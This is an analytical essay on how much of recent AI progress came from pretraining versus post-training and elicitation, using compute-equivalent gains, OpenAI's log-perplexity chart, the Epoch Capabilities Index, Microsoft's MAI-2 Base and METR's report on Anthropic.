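One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* shows that a model can need little elicitation in an area where it is strong. Given one prompt, Fable 5.2 turned a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. There seemed to be no public instructions, so it read the code of two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games. According to the same essay, the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The skeptics' calculation relies on this kind of unevenness, but it could also arise because the model simply lacks some of the skills.

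For GPT-6.2 Astra, the gap may lie mainly in understanding what people want. Mowshowitz says it can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what users want it to do, and that it is very useful to people who know how to draw out its intelligence. Skilled users are bringing out ability that others miss, so some of the model's ability is latent in ordinary use. However, if they succeed by spelling out every decision in advance, they are making up for an ability the model lacks rather than eliciting a latent one.

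Poor elicitation is a less plausible explanation for OpenAI's internal data than for the results of a small outside trial. The company controls the training, the harness and the budget, and its researchers have strong reasons to use the models well. If task horizons remain short there, the missing ability is probably hard to elicit. But Naam's figures describe everyday use, and researchers with deadlines don't look for the best prompt each time. The figures are therefore better evidence of how much ability goes unused in ordinary work than of the most a determined user could get.

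### Old models with new methods

The most direct way to measure how much ability earlier tests missed is to retest an old model, with its weights unchanged, using newer methods that don't supply the answers.

GPT-3's improvement on word problems is an early example of latent ability. More recently, Goemans and colleagues describe a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, as matching o3-mini by using recursive self-aggregation, a technique in which a model combines its own attempts into better ones over several rounds. All the additional material comes from the model itself, so this is strong evidence of latent ability in a small model. It doesn't show that an old model can match the current frontier, because o3-mini was already an older model when the Qwen version came out.

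Both examples probably overstate the typical gain, because researchers are more likely to publish a method that triples a score than one that does nothing. They would get a fairer estimate by choosing several old models and a broad set of tasks in advance, applying current methods to all of them and reporting every result.

The Remote Labor Index is a good place to start estimating untapped ability. It measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, while Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. The newer models also had stronger harnesses, so the sixfold increase combines the effects of better models and better harnesses. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 8.3% and 6.3% in the same round.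 If the harnesses were equally good, the difference between Opus and Fable must come from the models. To find out how much the harness contributed, the Center could run the original agent's model in the new harness. A rise from 2.5% to 6% would mean that the first test missed more than half of what the model could do, while a rise to 3% would mean it missed little.

Even a careful test of this kind can underestimate an old model, because people design new harnesses for new models. A harness that relies on long reasoning would have done little for GPT-4, which gained little from thinking longer. Training the old model to use the new harness might solve that problem, but it could also add abilities, so researchers would need the controls that distinguish new abilities from latent ones. Any improvement without training is therefore a lower bound on the model's untapped ability, and a disappointing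 result doesn't prove that it had none.

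## Measuring unlocked ability in units of pretraining compute

To compare falling log-perplexity, as in OpenAI's figures, with rising test scores, researchers ask how much more pretraining compute a developer would have needed to raise a score by as much as some later technique did. The answer is called the compute-equivalent gain. In August 2025, Epoch AI used it to estimate how much reasoning training had been worth, in four steps:

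1. Collect benchmark scores and estimates of pretraining compute for one family of models.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the compute.
3. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the improved model's score.
4. Divide that amount by the compute that went into training the model before the improvement.

The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 30% on a benchmark, and one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 50%. The odds of a correct answer have risen from 3:7 to even, a factor of 2.33. On a logistic curve, a common S-shape, each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP should score 70%. If reinforcement learning takes the second model from 50% to 70%, the gain is 10²⁶ divided by 10²⁵, or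 10. Other scores on the same curve give very different gains:

| Score after the improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3 |
| 70% | 10 |
| 80% | 43 |
| 90% | 390 |
| 95% | 3,000 |

Near the top of the accuracy scale, a difference of five points changes the estimated gain from 390 to 3,000, so I would put little weight on figures from nearly saturated benchmarks.

The gain depends just as much on how steeply the benchmark score rises with compute. On a benchmark where ten times the compute raises the score only from 50% to 55%, the same rise to 70% would count as a gain of about 17,000. A huge gain may therefore simply reflect that extra pretraining hardly helps on that benchmark.

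### Cheap improvements to finished models

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used this measure to compare techniques that developers apply after pretraining. They sorted the techniques into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organize a model's work), ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the techniques they studied improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by more than 5 would, and many as much as multiplying it by more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining.

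"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" relies on other people's experiments, so many of its figures are lower bounds. For example, a small GPT-3 model that used a trained checker to choose among 100 solutions did better on mathematical word problems than a fine-tuned version of the largest GPT-3. The large model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the checker was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

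| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | about 9 or more on several benchmarks | none | up to 10 times |
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | over 20 on some benchmarks, none in translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Checker that picks from 100 solutions | over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
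| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | about 5 in science, over 67 on harder problems | 10% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT (fine-tuning with human feedback) | over 3,900 for following instructions, none on many benchmarks | 0.3% | unchanged |

The InstructGPT figure is the least informative, because it measures how often people preferred the model's responses, which is what the training optimized. The estimates for fine-tuning on scientific papers also became implausible when Davidson and colleagues replaced the lower bounds with a fitted line. On the MATH benchmark, they estimated that this fine-tuning combined with majority voting was equivalent to using 1.2 million times as much pretraining compute.

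A large gain can come from new information rather than a latent ability. Majority voting uses only what the model can already produce, but a search engine supplies outside facts. The collection of scientific papers held 118 gigabytes of text, enough to teach a model a great deal. Adding up the gains in the table would therefore overstate how much ability was latent after pretraining.

Multiplying the gains from several techniques can overstate their combined effect. Three techniques that each match a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would together match a 1,000-fold increase if their effects were independent, but Davidson and colleagues expect much less when the techniques serve the same task. For example, a calculator reduces a model's arithmetic mistakes, which leaves fewer for a majority vote to correct.

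### Reasoning models

Epoch AI compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1's improvement was equivalent to training GPT-4o with about 9 times as much compute. Across other model pairs and two mathematics benchmarks, the equivalent increase ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

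The result depends on pairing each reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which is plausible but unconfirmed. It also paired o3 with GPT-4o, though it acknowledged that o3 may have come from GPT-4.1. If a reasoning model started from a better base model than the one it was paired with, the calculation counts some of the progress from pretraining as progress from reasoning training.

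Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, which let Epoch AI separate the gain from reasoning training and the gain from longer thinking. The two were roughly equal. Because they multiply, a tenfold gain split evenly is about 3.2-fold from each.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord (2025) interprets the same Claude data differently. He plots scores against the number of tokens and finds the older model only slightly below the newer model's trend. At equal length, training helped a little, and most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. Part of the disagreement arises because the newer model, even without extended thinking, produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so Epoch AI's figure for training includes some benefit from length. But Ord also credits reinforcement learning with making the longer chains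 useful, so the gain from length partly depends on training.

Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, but rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the rest. Reasoning models gained little at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction.

### From a gain to a rate

If training compute grows fivefold every year, a tenfold gain equals log 10 / log 5, or about 1.4 years of growth. Gains from 1-fold to 100-fold equal 0 to 2.9 years. At fourfold growth, which Epoch AI gives as the recent rate, a tenfold gain equals about 1.7 years.

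This doesn't mean that post-training is advancing tenfold a year. Suppose reasoning training delivers a tenfold gain in its first year and a twofold gain in its second. The combined gain is 20-fold, or about 4.5-fold a year, while compute that grows fivefold a year grows 25-fold over the same period. The first year alone would make post-training look far ahead. The estimated rate also depends on the starting date, since OpenAI had promising results from reasoning training in mid-2023, more than a year before it released o1. Davidson and colleagues suspect that some techniques, including majority voting, give one-time gains with little room for improvement.

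Pretraining methods also improve, so growth in raw compute understates progress. If these improvements cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, fivefold annual growth in compute has the effect of fifteenfold growth. A tenfold gain then equals only about 10 months of pretraining progress.

Nobody knows the rate of these improvements. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI collects estimates with central values from 3 to 20 times a year and error bars from about 1.1 to 300. The author's best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Both the best guess and the MIRI figure include post-training, so using either as the rate for pretraining would count the gain from reasoning on both sides of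 the comparison.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues for a much lower rate. It estimates that better learning algorithms have brought perhaps a tenfold improvement since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and one correction to how developers balance model size against data. As a check, the essay considers nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. Cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6, better algorithms 5, technical optimization 2.5 and better data 8. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they illustrate how training costs can fall greatly while algorithms improve modestly.

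Some innovations also become more valuable as training runs grow. In experiments described by Epoch AI, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer who kept the same transformer design and trained it with more compute would therefore seem to be making steady progress in algorithms. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a combined gain of about 3.5-fold from three improvements that work at any scale, compared with 10- to 50-fold or more from innovations that need large amounts of compute.

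There is even less evidence on the rate of post-training progress. The only yearly figure in Epoch AI's collection is Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold, for which the company gave no reasoning. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use after pretraining, so outsiders can't calculate a trend.

### How far reinforcement learning can grow

Reinforcement learning initially used much less compute than pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) reports that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3, released four months after o1, as it did for o1. This almost certainly refers to compute for reasoning training. Epoch AI also estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. If reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon match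 that of the largest training runs. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

Ord estimates that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would be worth about a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. The estimate draws on earlier work comparing inference with training, and on OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on a competition mathematics benchmark. In those charts, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute.

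Spread evenly over six tenfold steps, this makes each step worth about 2.2 times the pretraining compute. The benefit stays the same, but the cost climbs steeply:

| Tenfold increase in reinforcement learning | Increase in total training compute | Equivalent increase in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% of pretraining | 1.09 times | 2.2 times |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |
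| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times | 2.2 times |

If Ord's conversion rates are right, the first step adds a lot of ability for the compute it uses, and the third adds little. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in July 2025. Ord thought in November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000-fold figure rests on thin evidence, a few points on company charts, and that better algorithms can change the slope. In one study at much smaller scales, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope would make each tenfold step worth about 4.6 times the pretraining compute, close to the 5.5-fold increase required for the third step. The paper also argues that reinforcement learning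 enables some tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of inference-time compute. An exchange rate between the two has no meaning for those tasks.

At least one developer, Cursor, has used more compute for post-training than for pretraining the base model, according to its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). The company also reports increasing reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), Kourabi and Patel described the leading laboratories as intensely focused on scaling this kind of training. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports a similar shift at Scale AI, though that company sells training data and benefits from the demand. These accounts show where developers are putting their effort, but don't measure the return.

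FLOP counts understate how tightly budgets limit reinforcement learning. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, each operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

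Developers may run out of suitable tasks before they run out of money. Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task needs to be repeatable as well as checkable. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block them if they practiced buying things on its site. Developers can build copies of popular websites instead, but this takes a lot of labor.

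### Where the measure goes wrong

A gain of 100 implies a training run that may be impossible. Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough pretraining data for a run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's, and that machine-written data could change the curve. In such cases, the gain is a hypothetical extrapolation of the curve and doesn't measure how many years of pretraining a developer skipped.

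Algorithmic progress makes the curve understate the value of reasoning training, even where there is enough data. Suppose the larger of two models used 10 times the compute and training methods three times as efficient. The difference between their scores reflects 30 times the effective compute, but the curve shows it as the effect of 10 times. A reasoning model that improves by the same amount is then measured as gaining the equivalent of 10 times the compute, although matching it with the old methods would have taken 30 times.

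The choice of benchmarks, by contrast, inflates the estimate. Most benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. If 30% of someone's work resembled the mathematics tests and saw a tenfold gain, while the rest saw none, the geometric average gain would be about twofold.

The calculation also divides by training compute alone, so it omits the extra inference compute used by a model that writes 20 times as many tokens. It omits failed experiments too. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it examined. If reasoning training needs more experiments than pretraining does, it uses more compute than the final run suggests.

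### Why the credit has no unique split

Even perfect measurements would not always divide the credit between pretraining and post-training. Suppose a developer pretrains a new base model with ten times the compute and also improves post-training, which is worth a factor of 5 on either base model. In units of the original model's compute, the four possible combinations are worth:

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
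|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 1 | 5 |
| New base model | 10 | 50 |

As in the earlier grid of test scores, the split depends on the order of the upgrades. Post-training adds 40 of the 49 extra units if it comes second, but only 4 if it comes first. Taking logarithms solves the problem here, because it turns multiplication into addition. Pretraining then accounts for 59% of the logarithmic gain and post-training for 41%, in either order.

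That solution works only if the new post-training has the same effect on both base models, and there is good evidence that it often doesn't. The step-by-step sentence more than tripled the largest PaLM model's score but did almost nothing for the smallest. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that lowering the pretraining loss also improved the model's performance after reinforcement learning.

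Suppose instead that the new post-training gives a factor of only 2 on the old base model, but still 5 on the new one, so the top right cell changes from 5 to 2. Upgrading the base model first gives factors of 10 and then 5, so post-training still gets 41% of the credit. Upgrading post-training first gives factors of 2 and then 25, so its share falls to 18%, even though the final model is the same. Averaging the two orders gives 29%, but averaging them is only a convention.

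Reasoning training probably resembles this second case, since the original GPT-4 gained little from thinking longer. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate applies to base models of about GPT-4o's quality, and the same training might have produced a much smaller gain on an earlier model. Pretraining therefore accounts for part of the improvement, but we can't tell how much from the compute-equivalent gain.

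## Whether unlocking outpaced pretraining between 2022 and 2026

OpenAI's log-perplexity figures are probably the best public record of how one developer's pretraining improved over these four years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a comparable record for finished models. If the base models barely changed over some period while the finished models got much better, most of the improvement must have come from later stages, which either drew out old abilities or added new ones.

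The text of OpenAI's essay gives only rounded values. The three-decimal values below come from secondhand readings of its chart, except the score for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which Microsoft published. The last column assumes natural logarithms.

| Base model behind | Released | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 0.986 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 | 40% |
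| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 | about 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.871 | 42% |
| MAI-2 Base | pretraining announced October 2026 | 0.819 | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal OpenAI model | unreleased | 0.732 | 48% |

The readings for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 agree with rounded figures in OpenAI's text, but those for GPT-5.4 and the internal model could not be checked this way.

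OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March 2026, almost exactly three years after GPT-4 came out. Over those three years log-perplexity fell by 0.042, or about 0.014 a year. In the eight and a half months from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 Astra it fell by 0.110, or about 0.16 a year, 11 times as fast. Release dates only roughly indicate when a developer finished a base model, but even if a full year separated these two base models, log-perplexity would have fallen about eight times as fast as before.

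Pretraining had also moved quickly before GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the GPT-3.5 series in early 2022 and GPT-4 that August, so the fall of 0.073 between them took about half a year. That is roughly 0.15 a year, close to the 2026 rate. The long flat stretch followed GPT-4 and lasted up to GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3.

### The loss beside the index

The ECI combines 37 benchmarks into one number, as Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, explains. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The following scores are all for OpenAI models:

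| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The middle four scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 table, and the first comes from an earlier edition. The score for o1 differs by less than half a point between the two editions, so mixing them makes little difference here.

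From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while the loss hardly moved. By GPT-5.4, the index had risen by about 30 points in total and the loss had fallen by 0.042. The ratio of these changes does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the loss covers only the base model, while the index covers everything OpenAI did to its models, including reasoning training and longer chains of thought. Over the whole period, the ratio is about seven points per hundredth of log-perplexity, but over the years when the loss hardly moved, it is far larger.

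The units are also a problem. Epoch AI could have set GPT-5's score at 300 instead of 150, which would have changed every ratio. Log-perplexity has a natural unit, but a drop of 0.01 may add a different amount of ability at 0.90 than at 0.75.

We can still use the 2026 figures to get a rough upper limit on what pretraining contributed earlier. The index rose by 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI hasn't given a loss for Astra in its text, but Astra came after GPT-5.6 Sol, whose base model was at about 0.82, so the loss had probably fallen by at least 0.09 since GPT-5. If the lower loss produced all 17 points, which is a very generous assumption, each 0.01 drop in loss would be worth at most 1.9 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.042 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 would account for about 8 of the 30 points, and later training would have to account for the other 22.

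This calculation assumes that a given drop in loss added no more capability in the earlier years than in 2026. OpenAI expects smaller drops to bring larger leaps in intelligence as the loss approaches its lowest possible value, which would mean the earlier drops added less and would strengthen the conclusion. The calculation also treats the effects of pretraining and post-training as separate, although the same reasoning training probably improves a better base model more. The conclusion depends mostly on the chart being right about the flat years.

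### Two readings of the flat years

The timing of the index mostly fits Mowshowitz's reading that later stages produced nearly all of OpenAI's progress in these years. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and the next-longest lead was o1's, at a little over three months. Neither pretraining nor later stages advanced the frontier much during GPT-4's lead, so unlocking was not fast throughout 2023 to 2025.

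Epoch AI compared several ways of fitting the rise in ability on three measures. The best fit used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year on the ECI since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If progress without reasoning training would have followed the slower line, that training would account for 8 of every 14 points.

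That split is rough at best. The non-reasoning line includes ordinary post-training, and it may leave out some pretraining progress because developers put their best base models into reasoning systems after 2024. Epoch AI warns that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference-time compute and written reasoning arrived within a few months of one another, so the label "reasoning" doesn't isolate a single cause. A fourth measure, built from the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

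Todd points out that Epoch AI dates the faster trend to early 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. That makes it hard to credit reasoning training with the whole change, though people were saying at the time that pretraining had hit a wall. The index tracks the best model from any company, but OpenAI's loss figures cover only its own models, so other companies may have been improving their base models while OpenAI's loss was flat.

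OpenAI may also have been making pretraining progress that the line doesn't show. When pretraining becomes more efficient, a developer can train a better model for the same money or an equally good one for less. If efficiency improved threefold a year, then after the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 a developer could reach the same loss with about a twentieth of the compute. If OpenAI used the gains this way, a chart of its released models would show a flat line despite the large improvement in efficiency.

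GPT-4.5 is the best evidence that OpenAI faced this choice. Mowshowitz makes an exception for this very large model, released in February 2025, in his account of the flat years. On his reading of the chart, it scores about the same as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. OpenAI could therefore lower the loss in early 2025 if it was willing to pay for a bigger model, but it went back to a cheaper one for GPT-5.

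Epoch AI argued in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5. It said developers had only recently learned how to scale up reasoning training, which at that point improved models more than spending the same compute on a larger pretraining run. OpenAI could in principle have trained GPT-4.5 the same way, but reinforcement learning on such a large model would have been slow and expensive, and competitors were about to release new models. GPT-5's loss therefore reflects what OpenAI chose to release and is a poor measure of how good a base model the company could have built.

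OpenAI's prices fit this account. It charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in 2023 and $10 for GPT-5 in 2025, although cheaper chips and changes in its profit margin could explain part of the difference. Some outside observers have guessed that OpenAI was still using GPT-4o's base model for GPT-5.2. If so, the line is flat partly because OpenAI kept training the same network.

On either reading, a lower loss can't explain why GPT-5 was so much better than GPT-4, so most of the improvement must have come from something else. The readings differ on whether pretraining research stalled, and the second is more convincing on that point. That reading also makes it harder to divide the credit between pretraining and unlocking. If a model costs a tenth as much to run, a developer can let it write ten times as many tokens for the same money, both in reinforcement learning and in use. Some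 of the gains that show up as better reasoning may therefore have been affordable only because pretraining had become more efficient.

Two base models with equal loss may not be equally good starting points, either. Midtraining on reasoning traces can change how well a model responds to reinforcement learning, as in the Llama and Qwen experiments described earlier, but it might have little effect on the loss for ordinary code. If OpenAI made changes like that between 2023 and 2025, they would count as work on the base model but barely show up on the chart.

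### How far to trust the chart

According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubts it. He also relays a more specific concern, that the chart may not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI switched to o200k, which has about 200,000, for GPT-4o.

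A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose GPT-4 has a total loss of 913 on a file of 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.913 per token. If a new tokenizer splits the file into 960 tokens, a model with the same total loss averages 0.951. A later model that averaged 0.913 with the new tokenizer would have improved by about 4%, but it would look no better than GPT-4 on a chart that didn't correct for the change in tokenizer.

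This could change the estimate above a great deal. If the new vocabulary produced 4% fewer tokens, a hypothetical figure, GPT-5.4's score of 0.871 would be equivalent to about 0.836 on GPT-4's scale. The fall since GPT-4 would then be 0.077 instead of 0.042, and pretraining could have contributed up to about 15 points of the index's 30-point rise, instead of about 8. Only about half of the rise could be credited to later stages with certainty. The true difference on code could be much smaller than 4%, since OpenAI designed the new vocabulary largely to handle languages other than English. But even a small error of this kind would hide progress in the years when the line looks flat. It can't explain the steep fall in 2026 if all the recent models use o200k.

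Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggesting that companies may need to report bits per byte. This measure is the number of bits needed to encode a whole text divided by the text's size in bytes, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits it. A log-perplexity of 0.761 is 1.10 bits per token. If the average token covers four bytes, that is about 0.27 bits per byte, which a company with a different tokenizer could compare directly with its own figure.

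The test text is another weak point. Hindustan Times describes it as a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits there isn't much of it. Random error is probably not the main problem. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, the average over 100,000 independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.006, far less than the drop of 0.110 in 2026. Neighboring tokens are not independent, so the true error is larger, but much of it cancels out when we compare models because they are all tested on the same text.

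A bigger problem is that a model can get better at predicting OpenAI's code without becoming more intelligent. GPT-4 was trained before 2025, so a newer model would be better at predicting code that uses a library released that year simply because its training data covered the library. Developers have also put more code into their training data as programming became more important to their business, which should lower the loss on code faster than the loss on other text. And if AI models wrote part of the snapshot, later models might predict that part better because they trained on similar machine-written code. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much these effects matter, but all of them would make pretraining progress look faster than it was.

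OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem for its oldest models. It says that predicting code is not a fair test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data, and suggests comparing them with modern models on general text. It chose its own codebase for the published chart because it relies on those numbers most today. A second chart based on general text would help show whether the improvement in 2026 was broad or mostly in code.

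### The unknown floor

No model can reach a loss of zero, because part of any text is unpredictable. A programmer might pick "total" or "sum" as a variable name at random, and even the best possible predictor could only give each a 50% chance. OpenAI says it doesn't know how much of this randomness its test data contains.

Researchers usually find that the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as a power of the training compute. Suppose that it shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15, an illustrative value in the range that studies of language models have found. We can then work out how much effective compute, meaning raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, OpenAI would have needed for each fall:

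| Assumed floor | From GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 | From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 4 times | 965 times |

The floor must be below 0.732, since OpenAI's internal model reached that value. Within this range, the same chart is consistent with pretraining having advanced modestly in 2026 or almost a thousandfold in effective compute. The highest figure isn't realistic for eight months of work, which suggests that the floor is well below 0.7. In all three rows, however, pretraining advanced more in those eight months than in the three years before, so the conclusion that it sped up doesn't depend on knowing the floor.

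### Microsoft's model as a check

Microsoft tested MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's evaluation set with OpenAI's permission. Mowshowitz quotes Suleyman as saying that its score of 0.819 is roughly similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, and that the scores are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. LabIndex lists o200k as the tokenizer of Microsoft's previous base model as well.

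The result makes it less likely that recent OpenAI models score well just because they were trained on a lot of OpenAI's code. Microsoft's separately trained model did about as well as an OpenAI model from a few months earlier. The check isn't completely independent, since Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the evaluation set a special case. The result is also not evidence about the flat years.

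MAI-2 Base is a rough indication of how much more efficient pretraining has become. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), Microsoft trained the model (which the article calls MAI-Base-2) on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 80 billion for each token. If each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and Microsoft achieved 15% to 35% of that, the run took between 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lower-precision arithmetic could double those figures. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

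So Microsoft may have used between one and about five times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, and its model's loss is 0.094 lower. That is more than twice the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4. This rough calculation supports the view that pretraining methods improved a good deal while OpenAI's published line was flat. Comparing two endpoints can't show when those improvements happened, so some may be as recent as the 2026 models.

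TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports that Microsoft claims the model's pretraining was 4 to 12 times as efficient as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. The wide range suggests that the result depends heavily on the test, and nobody outside Microsoft has confirmed the claim.

### What changed in 2026

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It also says that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. This suggests that some of the work behind the 2026 models was done during the flat years, before any of it was released. Pretraining research can therefore be active during a lull in released base models.

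If a lower loss quickly turned into greater ability, the index should have risen much faster in 2026 as well. It rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which is faster than the 10 points a year OpenAI managed between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but close to the 14 points a year the frontier had already been gaining since September 2024. An elevenfold change in the rate of pretraining progress came with a fairly small change in how fast the finished models improved.

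One possible explanation is that later stages of training slowed down as pretraining sped up. Reasoning training had delivered its one-off jump by 2025, and each further improvement may have been harder to achieve. Another is that the new base models contain abilities that post-training has not yet brought out, in which case the amount of latent ability grew in 2026 even as benchmark scores kept rising. The loss on OpenAI's code may also be a poor indicator of the skills that the index measures. Given these figures, Mowshowitz is right to ask how much of the gain in capabilities shows up in perplexity at all.

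The index figures also end earlier than the loss figures. They stop at GPT-6 Astra in September, while the loss figures continue to GPT-6.2 in November and a later internal model. An average of many benchmarks can also miss a sudden change, since the index may contain few tasks as hard as the open mathematical problems that OpenAI's models began to settle.

Still, the claim that unlocking is outpacing pretraining is much weaker for 2026 than for the years before, because OpenAI's 2026 models were built on much better base models. The releases from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, taken alone, suggest that OpenAI was relying on its old base models.

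### Evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic has not published its log-perplexity, but METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and published a report on 5 November 2026. Its main finding, quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on the company's own version of the ECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

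METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI in research, which METR considers very uncertain. Neither finding shows which stage of training improved. An AI assistant can help a researcher design a better pretraining run or build better tasks for reinforcement learning, and both would look the same in the index.

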